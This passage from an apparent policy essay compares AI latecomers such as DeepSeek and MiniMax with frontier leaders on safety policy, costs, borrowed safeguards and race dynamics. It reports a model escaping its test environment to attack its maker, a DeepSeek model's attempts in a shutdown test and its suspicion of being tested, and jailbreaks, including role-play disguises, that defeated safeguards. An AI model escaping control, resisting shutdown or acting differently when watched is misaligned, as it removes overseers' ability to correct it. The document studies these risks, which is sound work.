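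DeepSeek's oversight will be mostly internal. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* says that the company's ethics committee must have at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Some members will therefore rule on products that their own teams built. However, outside experts may attend when DeepSeek thinks it necessary, and the teams that test models must be independent of the teams that release them.

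Outsiders will be able to check part of this, because DeepSeek must state in the document accompanying each new model which risks it assessed and why it decided to publish the model. But DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models, so outsiders may have to trust its conclusions in the cases that matter most.

### Other latecomers are tightening too

*Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Chinese start-up MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version of M4, its new flagship open-weight model, and will offer them only to a small number of approved Chinese research institutions.

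MiniMax found that M4 could break some modern encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken. M4 could also discover serious unknown flaws in widely used software, and combine flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems. MiniMax then strengthened those systems.

M4's abilities directly threatened MiniMax, its maker, which gave the company a selfish reason to take them seriously. A developer that bears more of the harm should start protecting against it earlier, by the same reasoning as in the calculation for a company that bears only 1/64 of it. A developer gets less of this kind of warning from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

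How well the limits work depends on how MiniMax imposed them. If it removed the abilities from the published weights, every copy of the model has the protection. If it only trained M4 to refuse, users may be able to undo that training.

Ma adds that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have also reportedly announced new restrictions. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper with an interest in presenting Chinese companies as responsible. Its description of MiniMax's findings comes from MiniMax, which benefits if people believe M4 is powerful. But a developer that only wanted to advertise M4 had no need to withhold some of its abilities.

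### What the leaders do now

The leaders are also changing their practice, which makes it harder to say whether the latecomers are catching up. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a group of "trusted partners", as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and opened it to the public on 9 July 2026. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #77* that OpenAI limited the preview because the US government had asked for time to assess the model. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. So at least some of the leaders' caution comes from their government rather than from their wealth or values.

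In November 2026 the leaders also slowed some of their own development. Liu reports that OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused the training of internal models to meet its safety standards. Anthropic wanted more time to improve its protections, so it postponed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January.

The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the leaders, so these two-month delays probably use up much of their lead. If the reports are accurate, the leaders are still willing to give up that time for safety.

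Yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to the summer index's reviewers, as reported by Axios. The Future of Life Institute says the same four companies also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their promises to pause, then reportedly delayed training anyway within months, so their written policies would have been a poor guide to what they did. DeepSeek has written a strict policy but has not yet released a model under it, so its policy may also be a poor guide to what it will do.

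### Comparing DeepSeek with the leaders at the same stage

Anthropic published its first policy on severe risks in September 2023, 39 months before DeepSeek did. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

We would expect part of this delay from a latecomer. If DeepSeek's models had always been 8 months behind, it would have matched Anthropic by publishing a policy in May 2024, but it published one 31 months later. The next table repeats the calculation for each leader and for other gaps in capability. It includes a gap of 18 months because DeepSeek started only in 2023 and its early models may have been further behind than its recent ones.

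| Gap in capability | Months later than Anthropic at the same stage | Months later than OpenAI | Months later than Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 37 | 34 | 29 |
| 8 months | 31 | 28 | 23 |
| 18 months | 21 | 18 | 13 |

DeepSeek adopted its policy at a later stage than the leaders had adopted theirs, and was more than a year late even in the most generous case. China did the opposite with catalytic converters, adopting them at an earlier stage than the leading countries had.

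The delay also looks bad because models became more capable in the meantime. The leaders wrote their first policies before their models could carry out serious cyberattacks, but by the time DeepSeek published its policy, people could already download models that build working exploits.

However, a policy's date is a poor guide to its quality. The leaders' first policies mainly covered models that stayed on their own servers. DeepSeek's policy addresses the harder problem of weights that the company can't recall, and ChinaTechNews says people describe it as China's first frontier risk policy designed for open-weight releases. DeepSeek may have skipped some of the weaker early versions, as countries that were late to remove lead from petrol skipped some of the pioneers' gradual steps.

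Anthropic is also an unusual standard, because its founders started the company largely out of concern about safety. And DeepSeek may have tested its models before it had a public policy. The comparison is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek was slow to make public commitments, but much weaker evidence about how carefully it tested its earlier models.

Z.ai and MiniMax are both Chinese latecomers that publish weights, but they handled dangerous models differently. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 despite the model's skill at building exploits. MiniMax found dangerous cyber skills in M4 and held some of them back, which is closer to what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The traits MiniMax shares with Z.ai therefore didn't force it to release everything it had. The comparison isn't exact, because the two models may differ in how dangerous they are and MiniMax had a few more months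 to see how others reacted to GLM-5.3.

### Is it lateness, money, open weights or nationality?

Latecomers do less about safety than the leaders do, but this could be because they started late or because of something else many of them share.

Three of the nine developers in the safety index are Chinese, and two of those did better than xAI and Mistral. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was better protected than the other Chinese models. So being Chinese doesn't determine how much a developer does about safety. But the top three developers in the index are all American, so we can't tell from it whether a Chinese frontier developer would be as careful as they are.

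**Open weights.** Publishing weights weakens protection, as the shutdown test showed. But developers who do so can still test a model first and be open about its risks. Meta published its framework for severe risks in February 2025, when open weights were central to its strategy. The effect of publishing weights on a company's overall safety effort is less clear. Meta rose in the safety index after it launched Muse Spark, a closed model. Keeping the model closed may have helped its grade, but the company could have improved for other reasons.

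Rich latecomers don't reliably do more about safety than poorer ones. xAI failed, and the Chinese technology giants can't be publishing safety results for more than a small share of their models. Meta did better, so money may still help a company that decides to spend it on safety. This evidence doesn't show what share of its resources each developer spends on safety, which we would need to know to call safety a luxury good.

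Much of the unfavourable evidence comes from organisations with something to gain. CAISI belongs to the US government, which regards China as a rival in AI. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the Future of Life Institute wants stricter rules. But Concordia AI, which is Chinese, also found a worrying result in a DeepSeek model, and the British government's institute agreed with CAISI about Kimi K3. Rivalry between the United States and China is therefore unlikely to explain all the weaknesses, though it could affect which models get tested and how the testers describe the results.

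The remaining explanation is that the low-ranked companies are all behind the frontier. But the leaders also differ from the latecomers in ways unrelated to being first. They have dealt with their governments about severe risks for longer, and some hired safety researchers from the start. A developer that took the lead wouldn't immediately acquire those habits.

### Why now?

In October, Peng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion, with backing from the technology giant Tencent. DeepSeek's policy came about two months later. This looks like a wealth effect, in which DeepSeek did more about safety after it got richer. New investors may also have asked for a policy to protect their money.

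Other causes fit the timing just as well. Concordia AI's test came out about a week before DeepSeek's policy. DeepSeek probably didn't write the 12-page policy and set up a committee in that time, but the test may have affected when it published the policy. The leaders had reportedly delayed training in November, and open-weight models had become much better at cyberattacks over the summer. New laws could matter too.

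DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent acted on safety at about the same time, which suggests a shared cause. They differ enormously in wealth, so they are unlikely to have all become rich enough to care about safety in the same few months. Similarly, in February 2025 Meta and Amazon published their safety frameworks and xAI published a draft. All three had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks before the next summit, so the deadline explains the timing better than their growth does.

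Capability is harder to rule out as the cause. The leading Chinese developers have similarly capable models, so they may all have reached a dangerous level at about the same time and reacted to it. That would be a kind of turning point, but it would depend on the models' capability rather than their developers' wealth.

The next few releases should provide better evidence. If DeepSeek builds the most capable open-weight model in one of its four risk areas, its policy will require extra analysis and the committee's approval before it publishes the weights. If it then delays the weights, or releases a version without the most dangerous abilities, the policy will have changed DeepSeek's behavior. If it publishes everything on the usual schedule with a short statement that the risks are acceptable, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the model was safe or the policy was weak.

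## What does safety cost a latecomer, and how much can it borrow?

If DeepSeek's new policy leads it to hold back a model's weights, the company will lose some of the users who would have downloaded it. That loss is part of the safety tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a model safer. Latecomers can avoid much of the research cost by copying methods, tests and even whole filters from others, but filters that run on a developer's servers aren't included when someone downloads the model.

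### What the tax consists of

Fixed costs include writing tests and employing people who can interpret the results. Few developers publish these costs, but staff numbers give a rough idea of them. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work in November 2026. If each costs $500,000 a year, which is a guess, 100 of them cost $50 million, almost half of Z.ai's 2025 revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate, the same team would cost Anthropic less than 0.1% of its annual revenue.

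Other costs grow with use, because a filter has to check every request. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes AI filters that block attempts to get information about weapons. They added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, and the model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) added only about 1% to the computing. It screens everything with a filter that uses little computing and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more.

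A cheap latecomer model would still be cheap even with the older filters. On AISI's figures, a 23.7% increase would raise the price of a cyber task on GLM-5.2 from $6.12 to $7.57, still half of what it costs on Claude Opus 4.6. A 1% increase would add six cents. Price competition is therefore a poor reason to leave out this kind of filter, though a developer would still have to pay people to investigate the accounts it flags.

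*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same idea to whole AI agents. It proposes reserving expensive, very safe agents for tasks that could lead to catastrophe, which it puts at under 1% of all tasks. If such an agent costs ten times as much as an ordinary one and handles 1% of tasks, the average cost per task rises by 9%. If it costs 100 times as much, the average roughly doubles. The savings also depend on recognising dangerous tasks in advance, which is hard when an attacker splits one into harmless-looking pieces.

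Delay can cost much more. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company will postpone its next pretraining run by six weeks or more. It will use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and was not responding to any particular incident. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) adds that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus also mentions a delay of more than a month to guard against theft, but this may be the same delay.

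Nobody has published what those six weeks will cost. As a rough guide, suppose a six-week delay sets all of a company's revenue growth back by six weeks. If its revenue doubles every year, as Z.ai's has, revenue at any later date is about 8% lower than it would have been. If revenue grows by 45% a quarter, as Anthropic's did in the third quarter, it is about 16% lower. Unlike a fixed cost, this loss doesn't become a smaller share of revenue as a company grows.

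Safety training can also make a model worse at other things, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (2026) cites studies in which training on human feedback lowered scores on reasoning tests, and others in which safety training reduced performance by a small but measurable amount. The loss varied between tasks, so no single percentage describes it.

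Some safeguards drive customers away. A developer that stores users' conversations can search them for signs of abuse, but a bank or law firm may not want its confidential material on someone else's servers. Mowshowitz lists customers' problems with data retention for Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, among the reasons its growth slowed in the third quarter. Some of Anthropic's other models were also unpopular, and OpenAI had an impressive new one, so how much the retention policy alone contributed is unknown. Even Anthropic, one of the richest developers, relaxed this safeguard somewhat when it annoyed customers. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that in November the company started letting business customers keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

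### When a fixed cost looks like a luxury

Suppose a proper testing programme costs $20 million a year, whatever the developer's size. That is 10% of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $200 million, and 0.02% for one with $100 billion. Suppose also that all developers care equally about safety, and that each will pay for the programme if it costs no more than 2% of revenue.

| Revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Does the developer buy it? | Share actually spent |
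|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 10% | no | 0% |
| $1 billion | 2% | yes | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | yes | 0.2% |
| $100 billion | 0.02% | yes | 0.02% |

The developers value safety equally, but the smallest one spends a smaller share of its revenue on safety than the others do because it can't buy a tenth of a testing programme. If we compared only the smallest developer with any one of the others, safety would therefore look like a luxury.

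The rest of the table shows how to tell the two explanations apart. As developers get richer, the share they spend on safety keeps rising if safety is a true luxury, but jumps once and then falls if the cause is a fixed cost. Checking this would require the safety budgets of several developers on both sides of the jump, and developers don't publish them.

If safety is a true luxury, the main hope is that latecomers get richer or that someone forces them to act sooner, whereas if the obstacle is a fixed cost, someone can make the programme cheaper. If shared tests cut the price from $20 million to $4 million, the developer with $200 million would buy it at once, without growing or changing its values.

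Real testing is easier to divide than this. A small developer can test for one danger at a time, and a large one usually runs more tests because it has more products. Revenue also understates what some latecomers can afford. The $20 million programme would take 19% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, but only about 0.03% of its stock market value in July 2026. Fixed costs may explain why a start-up with little funding does no testing, but they would only weakly explain a lack of testing at Z.ai and would not explain one at Alibaba or xAI.

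### A tax that may peak

The safety tax may also change as AI becomes more capable. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of safety problem. Some have a lasting solution. For example, once builders learn to use fire-resistant materials, they can use them in larger buildings too. Others keep returning in new forms, as in computer security, where each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers more ways in.

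The safety tax on a technology is S/C, where C is the total that developers have invested in its capability and S is the total they need to invest in safety to keep it safe. If a problem has a lasting solution, S stops rising once somebody finds it, and the tax falls towards zero as C grows. If the problem keeps returning, S keeps rising too. Cotton-Barratt expects most technologies to have both kinds of problem, so that the tax climbs to a peak while the main problem is unsolved and then settles at a lower long-run level. The invented numbers in this table follow that pattern.

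| Total spent on capability | Safety spending needed | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.1 million | 1% |
| $100 million | $5 million | 5% |
| $1 billion | $200 million | 20% |
| $10 billion | $500 million | 5% |
| $100 billion | $2 billion | 2% |

The amount needed rises in every row, but the tax peaks in the third row and then falls. A developer that always spent exactly what was needed would spend a growing share on safety until it reached that peak. An observer who saw only those years could easily mistake safety for a luxury good, when the developer was responding to the technology and not to its own wealth.

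Copying lowers a latecomer's safety tax (its safety spending as a percentage of its capability spending) only if it can copy a larger share of the safety work than of the capability work. Suppose the pioneer spent $1 billion on capability and $200 million on safety, a tax of 20%. A latecomer that can copy three-quarters of the safety work and four-fifths of the capability work pays $50 million for safety and $200 million for capability. Its safety bill is a quarter of the pioneer's, but its safety tax is higher, at 25%.

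Safety is also a matter of degree, so Cotton-Barratt imagines a set of curves, each showing the investment needed to keep risk below a certain level. If developers will pay only a 5% tax, the curves show how much risk remains. For AI, the curves may lie far apart because nobody knows how hard the problem is, so a 5% tax could be plenty or far too little.

In Cotton-Barratt's judgement, the cost of safety will probably peak when AI systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If he is right, today's low costs are a poor guide to later ones. A latecomer a few months behind the leaders would also reach the peak before they had much time to find and publish a solution.

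### What a latecomer can borrow

At today's level of capability, the leaders and various institutes have already published a good deal that a latecomer can use.

A developer can base its risk policy on an existing one. DeepSeek, for example, took some of its red lines from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which is now in its second version, as ChinaTechNews notes. The first version, from 2025, sets out six steps, from identifying risks to deciding who is responsible for them. It also defines yellow lines, which are early warnings that a model is approaching a red line. Copying these definitions costs almost nothing, but a developer still needs people who can tell whether its model has crossed a line.

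Tests are partly reusable too. AISI gives away Inspect, the software it built to run evaluations, and researchers have published sets of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. Even tests that developers may have trained on are enough to show that a model has no refusal training.

A latecomer can also hire an evaluator, as DeepSeek did when it commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The assessment covers the same dangers as DeepSeek's later policy. Concordia AI designed and interpreted the tests, DeepSeek had no veto over the findings, and the two agreed on the fee in advance. Because DeepSeek ordered the assessment, it was probably part of the same effort as the policy rather than outside pressure that led to it.

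Several developers publish free safety classifiers, which are small models that check a larger model's inputs and outputs. Meta released its first Llama Guard in 2023, and Alibaba and OpenAI followed with Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025. The smallest Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion parameters, while DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 has 1.7 trillion, according to Willison's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (2026). The classifier therefore costs a small fraction as much to run. A free classifier is probably weaker than a leader's private one, because attackers can download it and practise against it.

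### Safety added by someone else

Other organisations sometimes add missing safeguards to an open-weight model themselves. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with weak safeguards. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that when CAISI tried public jailbreaks on R1 and two other DeepSeek models, the models gave detailed answers to harmful requests in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for American models. The American group included an open-weight model from OpenAI, so publishing weights doesn't by itself explain the difference.

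Huawei and Zhejiang University then trained a safer version of R1, called DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Ticong cites Huawei's claim that it blocks nearly all common threats. Reuters reported in September 2025 that the new model lost less than 1% of R1's performance, also by Huawei's figures. But its success rate at blocking threats fell to 40% when users disguised their requests, for example as role-play. The threats it blocked also included politically sensitive speech, so part of the effort went into meeting China's censorship rules, which doesn't help prevent cyberattacks.

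The case does show that a latecomer can get safety training for free, because Huawei and the university paid for it. DeepSeek had no apparent part in the project. A company that wants a more cautious model can choose R1-Safe, but a criminal will download the original, which is still available.

Companies that host open-weight models can add filters as well. PointGuard AI's *PointGuard Labs Report* found that the filters on Microsoft's Azure service cut R1's failure rate from 37.6% to 5% on jailbreak tests and from 14.8% to 4% on toxic language. (Its jailbreaks were evidently easier than CAISI's.) Yet the overall risk score fell only from 8.4 to 8.3 out of 10, because the model still failed often in other critical areas. PointGuard sells AI security products, so it benefits when customers worry, but its results fit the general pattern that a borrowed filter can work very well against the problems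 it was built for and do little about others.

### Does copying a model copy its safeguards?

Latecomers may also borrow from the leaders without permission. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. If distillation transferred safeguards as well as abilities, it would be a shortcut to both.

The evidence suggests that safeguards mostly don't carry over when one model is distilled from another. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. If he is right, K3 learned a great deal from a well-protected model but did not pick up its caution about cyberattacks.

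Distillation may also have passed on a gap in the model's knowledge. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so the data collected from Fable would contain few answers to such requests. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why K3 did well on general tests but scored only 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 76% for the leading American models. K3 gained full control of a target in none of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20.

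This is a plausible guess based on an allegation, and there are simpler explanations. GLM-5.2 was also weak at exploits, so Chinese developers may have trained their models less on this skill. The weakness didn't last. Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, caught up with an Anthropic model from June about three months later.

Controlled experiments give better evidence about refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues took a small Llama model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They trained it further on Alpaca, a set of ordinary questions with answers written by an OpenAI model. Training on a leader's everyday answers weakened the model's safeguards, even though nothing in this step was meant to make it dangerous. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from under 1% to about 16%.

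Hidden traits can pass from one model to another, but only under narrow conditions. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to like owls, but only when both models had started from the same base model. A latecomer that trains its own base model is therefore unlikely to pick up the caution of a leader's model by training on answers that don't show it.

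A developer could copy the leading model's refusals with little extra work, by asking it harmful questions and training on its responses. But a developer collecting answers to make its own model more capable has no use for refusals and will normally throw them away, so a latecomer will copy the safeguards only if it wants them.

### What stays on the server

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), which audited four leading chatbots, distinguishes the safety a developer trains into a model's weights from the filters it adds when it offers the model as a service. Every product built on the weights inherits the trained safety but not the filters.

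In the shutdown test from Concordia AI's report on V4 Pro 0813, filters cut the DeepSeek model's attempts from 40% to 12%. Willison confirms that anyone can download the model. Concordia AI also measured how much the filters help against jailbreaks.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that adapt to the model's defences | cut safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 |
| Adding filters against such attacks | raised scores by 18.2 to 47.3 points, most of all for biological risks |

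With its filters on, DeepSeek's model was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models that Concordia AI tested, so DeepSeek can evidently build or buy decent protection. Downloaded copies of the model don't have these filters, and safety drops most for biological risks, where misuse could do some of the worst harm.

The model's behaviour in real use could be better or worse than the shutdown figures suggest. Concordia AI found that it often suspected it was being tested, particularly in this kind of test. The comparison may also understate the danger of open weights, because Concordia AI tested the model through an online connection and could not train away its refusals.

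The new version was much safer than the April one, and its dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight models in every area tested. Abilities that weak would put it in L1, the lowest tier of DeepSeek's later policy.

A developer that publishes weights can still attach a licence that forbids harmful uses. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, points out that developers often rely on such terms without a way to enforce them. A licence won't stop an anonymous attacker, though it may restrain a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect.

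### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can remove dangerous material from a model's training text so that the model never learns it. This is one safeguard that still works fairly well after a latecomer downloads the model.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. To filter the text, they used a list of suspicious terms to pick out documents that might help someone build a biological weapon, then had a small AI model review those documents and remove the dangerous ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, which would be less than $500,000 on a run that costs $50 million.

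The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tests but had little of the dangerous knowledge. When the researchers tried to restore it by training on biothreat-related text, the filtered models substantially resisted relearning it through 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (short pieces of text). Earlier methods, which try to make a finished model safer, have usually failed within a few dozen steps.

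Filtering doesn't help if the user supplies the information. When the researchers gave a filtered model dangerous documents, it could still use them, and an attacker could connect the model to a search engine. A developer also has to filter before training starts, so filtering can't fix a model that is already trained, and a company that builds on someone else's weights has to accept the original developer's choices. The experiment used small models and covered one kind of danger. Filtering will probably be harder for cyberattacks, because a model trained without information about software flaws is not much use for fixing them.

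| What a latecomer can borrow | What it still has to pay for | Does the protection survive a download? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk frameworks and tests | experts, computing, possible delay | only if they change what the developer releases |
| Safety classifiers | a check on every request | no |
| Refusal training | examples, training, perhaps some lost ability | yes, but users can often undo it |
| Filtering of training data | under 1% more training computing in one study | yes, and it is hard to undo |

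### Cheap enough to adopt early?

Latecomer countries tended to adopt clean technology early when it was cheap or useful, it came built in, it was required and checked, and local firms had the skills to use it. AI safeguards meet some of these conditions better than others.

Many safeguards are now cheap. A classifier or a filtered training set uses around 1% of the computing involved, at least in the published examples. But a cheap safeguard isn't always useful to the customer. Protection against hijacking helps the buyer, but few customers will pay more for a model that refuses to help somebody else make a weapon. As with catalytic converters, a low price alone may not persuade developers to adopt such refusals.

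Safeguards also rarely come built in. A country that imports modern cars gets their catalytic converters too, but a developer that distils a leading model seems to get its capabilities without its safeguards. A company that builds on an open-weight model does inherit its refusal training and any filtering of its training data. A few careful developers of popular open-weight models could therefore protect many products built on them, but only as long as the people using the models want to keep that protection.

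A lack of local skill is not much of an obstacle, at least in China. Concordia AI can run a serious evaluation, Alibaba makes its own classifiers, and Huawei and Zhejiang University can retrain a model whose safety another company neglected. Chinese AI developers are in a much stronger position than Chinese carmakers without foreign partners were around 2000. Smaller developers elsewhere can use most of the same tools because their makers have published them.

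A latecomer with a modest budget could therefore match many of the leaders' earlier safeguards, and a lack of money would be a weak explanation if it didn't. But published methods can't make up for the time it spends on extra testing. If a developer three months behind the leaders spends six extra weeks testing a model, it releases the model four and a half months behind them.

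## Does falling behind make a developer take more risk?

A latecomer may refuse to spend extra weeks on testing even if it has plenty of money. A developer can be rich and still be behind. Amazon is rich but trails the leaders, and Google had far more money than OpenAI but was behind it when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. If lateness itself makes developers cut corners, a latecomer could get rich and still cut them.

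### Why a trailing team cuts safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

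A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the two teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams with e = 1, each team knows its own capability, but knows only that its rival's is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, where neither team would gain by changing its choice, each sets its safety level s to half its capability c. A team with a capability of 0.9 accepts a 55% chance of disaster if it wins, and a team with a capability of 0.2 accepts a 90% chance.

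The weaker team takes more risk because it has less to lose. A small cut in safety improves either team's chance of winning by the same amount. But the extra danger only matters to a team if it wins, and the weaker team probably won't. Money isn't a factor, since the teams have no budgets and the only downside of safety is that it slows them down.

In this model the more capable team always wins, so the trailing team's recklessness never hurts anyone. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck affect who wins, and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also lets the losers' systems cause harm. The more the total risk depended on the losers, the more dangerous the race became,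 because losers tended to be laggards who had cut corners and because each player relied on the others to be careful.

That version fits today's latecomers better. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 didn't have to win a race before attackers could use it.

### How the size of the gap matters

AI developers know roughly how their models compare with their rivals' because outsiders regularly measure them. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, when teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader's level of safety depends on the size of its lead, Δ.

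To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The follower is indifferent between the two when

s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ/e

This is the highest level of safety the leader can choose without tempting the follower to overtake it.

| Leader's lead (Δ) | Chance of disaster when e = 1 | Chance of disaster when e = 0.5 |
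|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | none |
| 1 | none | none |

A follower can make the world more dangerous without releasing anything. If it narrows the gap from 0.5 to 0.1, the leader drops its precautions to stay ahead.

Knowing more about rivals can also increase the danger. With two teams, capabilities between 0 and 1, and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and 67% if both teams know both. Emery and colleagues found that this result depends on the more capable team being almost certain to win. When luck matters more, teams that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close still cut corners. A latecomer two years behind might therefore take less risk than one two months behind.

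These models assume a single race in which the losers get nothing. Real developers release a new AI model every few months and can earn money in second or fifth place, so falling behind should frighten them less.

### An experiment with 338 people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play an idealised AI race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, 44% of whom were South African. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

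Each person played the part of a company racing against one other. In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. They also earned points in each round:

| Player's choice | Points if the rival chose Safe | Points if the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. When it ended, the player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen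 Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

Losers faced no setback, so a player who was far behind risked little by choosing Unsafe. Trailing teams have the same incentive in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with one of 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, and 64% in a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later.

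They then looked for other patterns and found the effect named in the paper's title, which depended on what had happened in the previous round. The next table gives results from their fullest model, showing how the odds of choosing Unsafe changed with each step a player was behind.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe, per step behind |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 1.34 times as high |
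| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | 1.08 times as high |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | 0.84 times as high |
| Both chose Unsafe | 0.81 times as high |

After both players chose Safe, being one step behind raises a player's chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%, if it would otherwise have been 50%. This effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) in an analysis that leaves out players' first-round choices. After a player had chosen Unsafe, being behind seems to have made them less likely to choose it again. In a simpler analysis that doesn't separate these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

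The rival's last move predicted Unsafe choices much better than falling behind did. When a player had just played Safe and the rival Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times what they were after both had played Safe, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. So the experiment is better evidence that people copy unsafe rivals than that falling behind makes them take more risk.

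Even the link between falling behind and choosing Unsafe may not be causal. Players got ahead by choosing Unsafe, so those in front included many people who were inclined to choose it whatever their position.

The experiment separates being behind from being poor, because players couldn't spend their winnings on safety or speed. But it differs from the AI industry in several ways. Everyone started level, so nobody was a latecomer. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas much of the harm from an AI model falls on outsiders. And a company with lawyers, investors and a reputation may not behave like someone playing for a few pounds. The experiment also had no comparison group without a rival, so we can't tell from the results how much risk people would have taken if they hadn't been racing.

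### When more money makes a race safer

The planner who buys more safety as the world gets richer has no rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how extra resources affect firms that do. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe.

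If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

Giving every firm more resources also makes AGI arrive sooner, but its effect on the risk reverses once there are enough firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, extra resources may make AI safer when there are few firms, because each can then pursue both speed and safety. It follows that extra resources make AI more dangerous when there are many firms.

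| Number of firms | Expected value of achieving AGI, for a firm | Effect of more resources per firm on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below the cutoff | positive | lowers it |
| Above the cutoff | negative | raises it |

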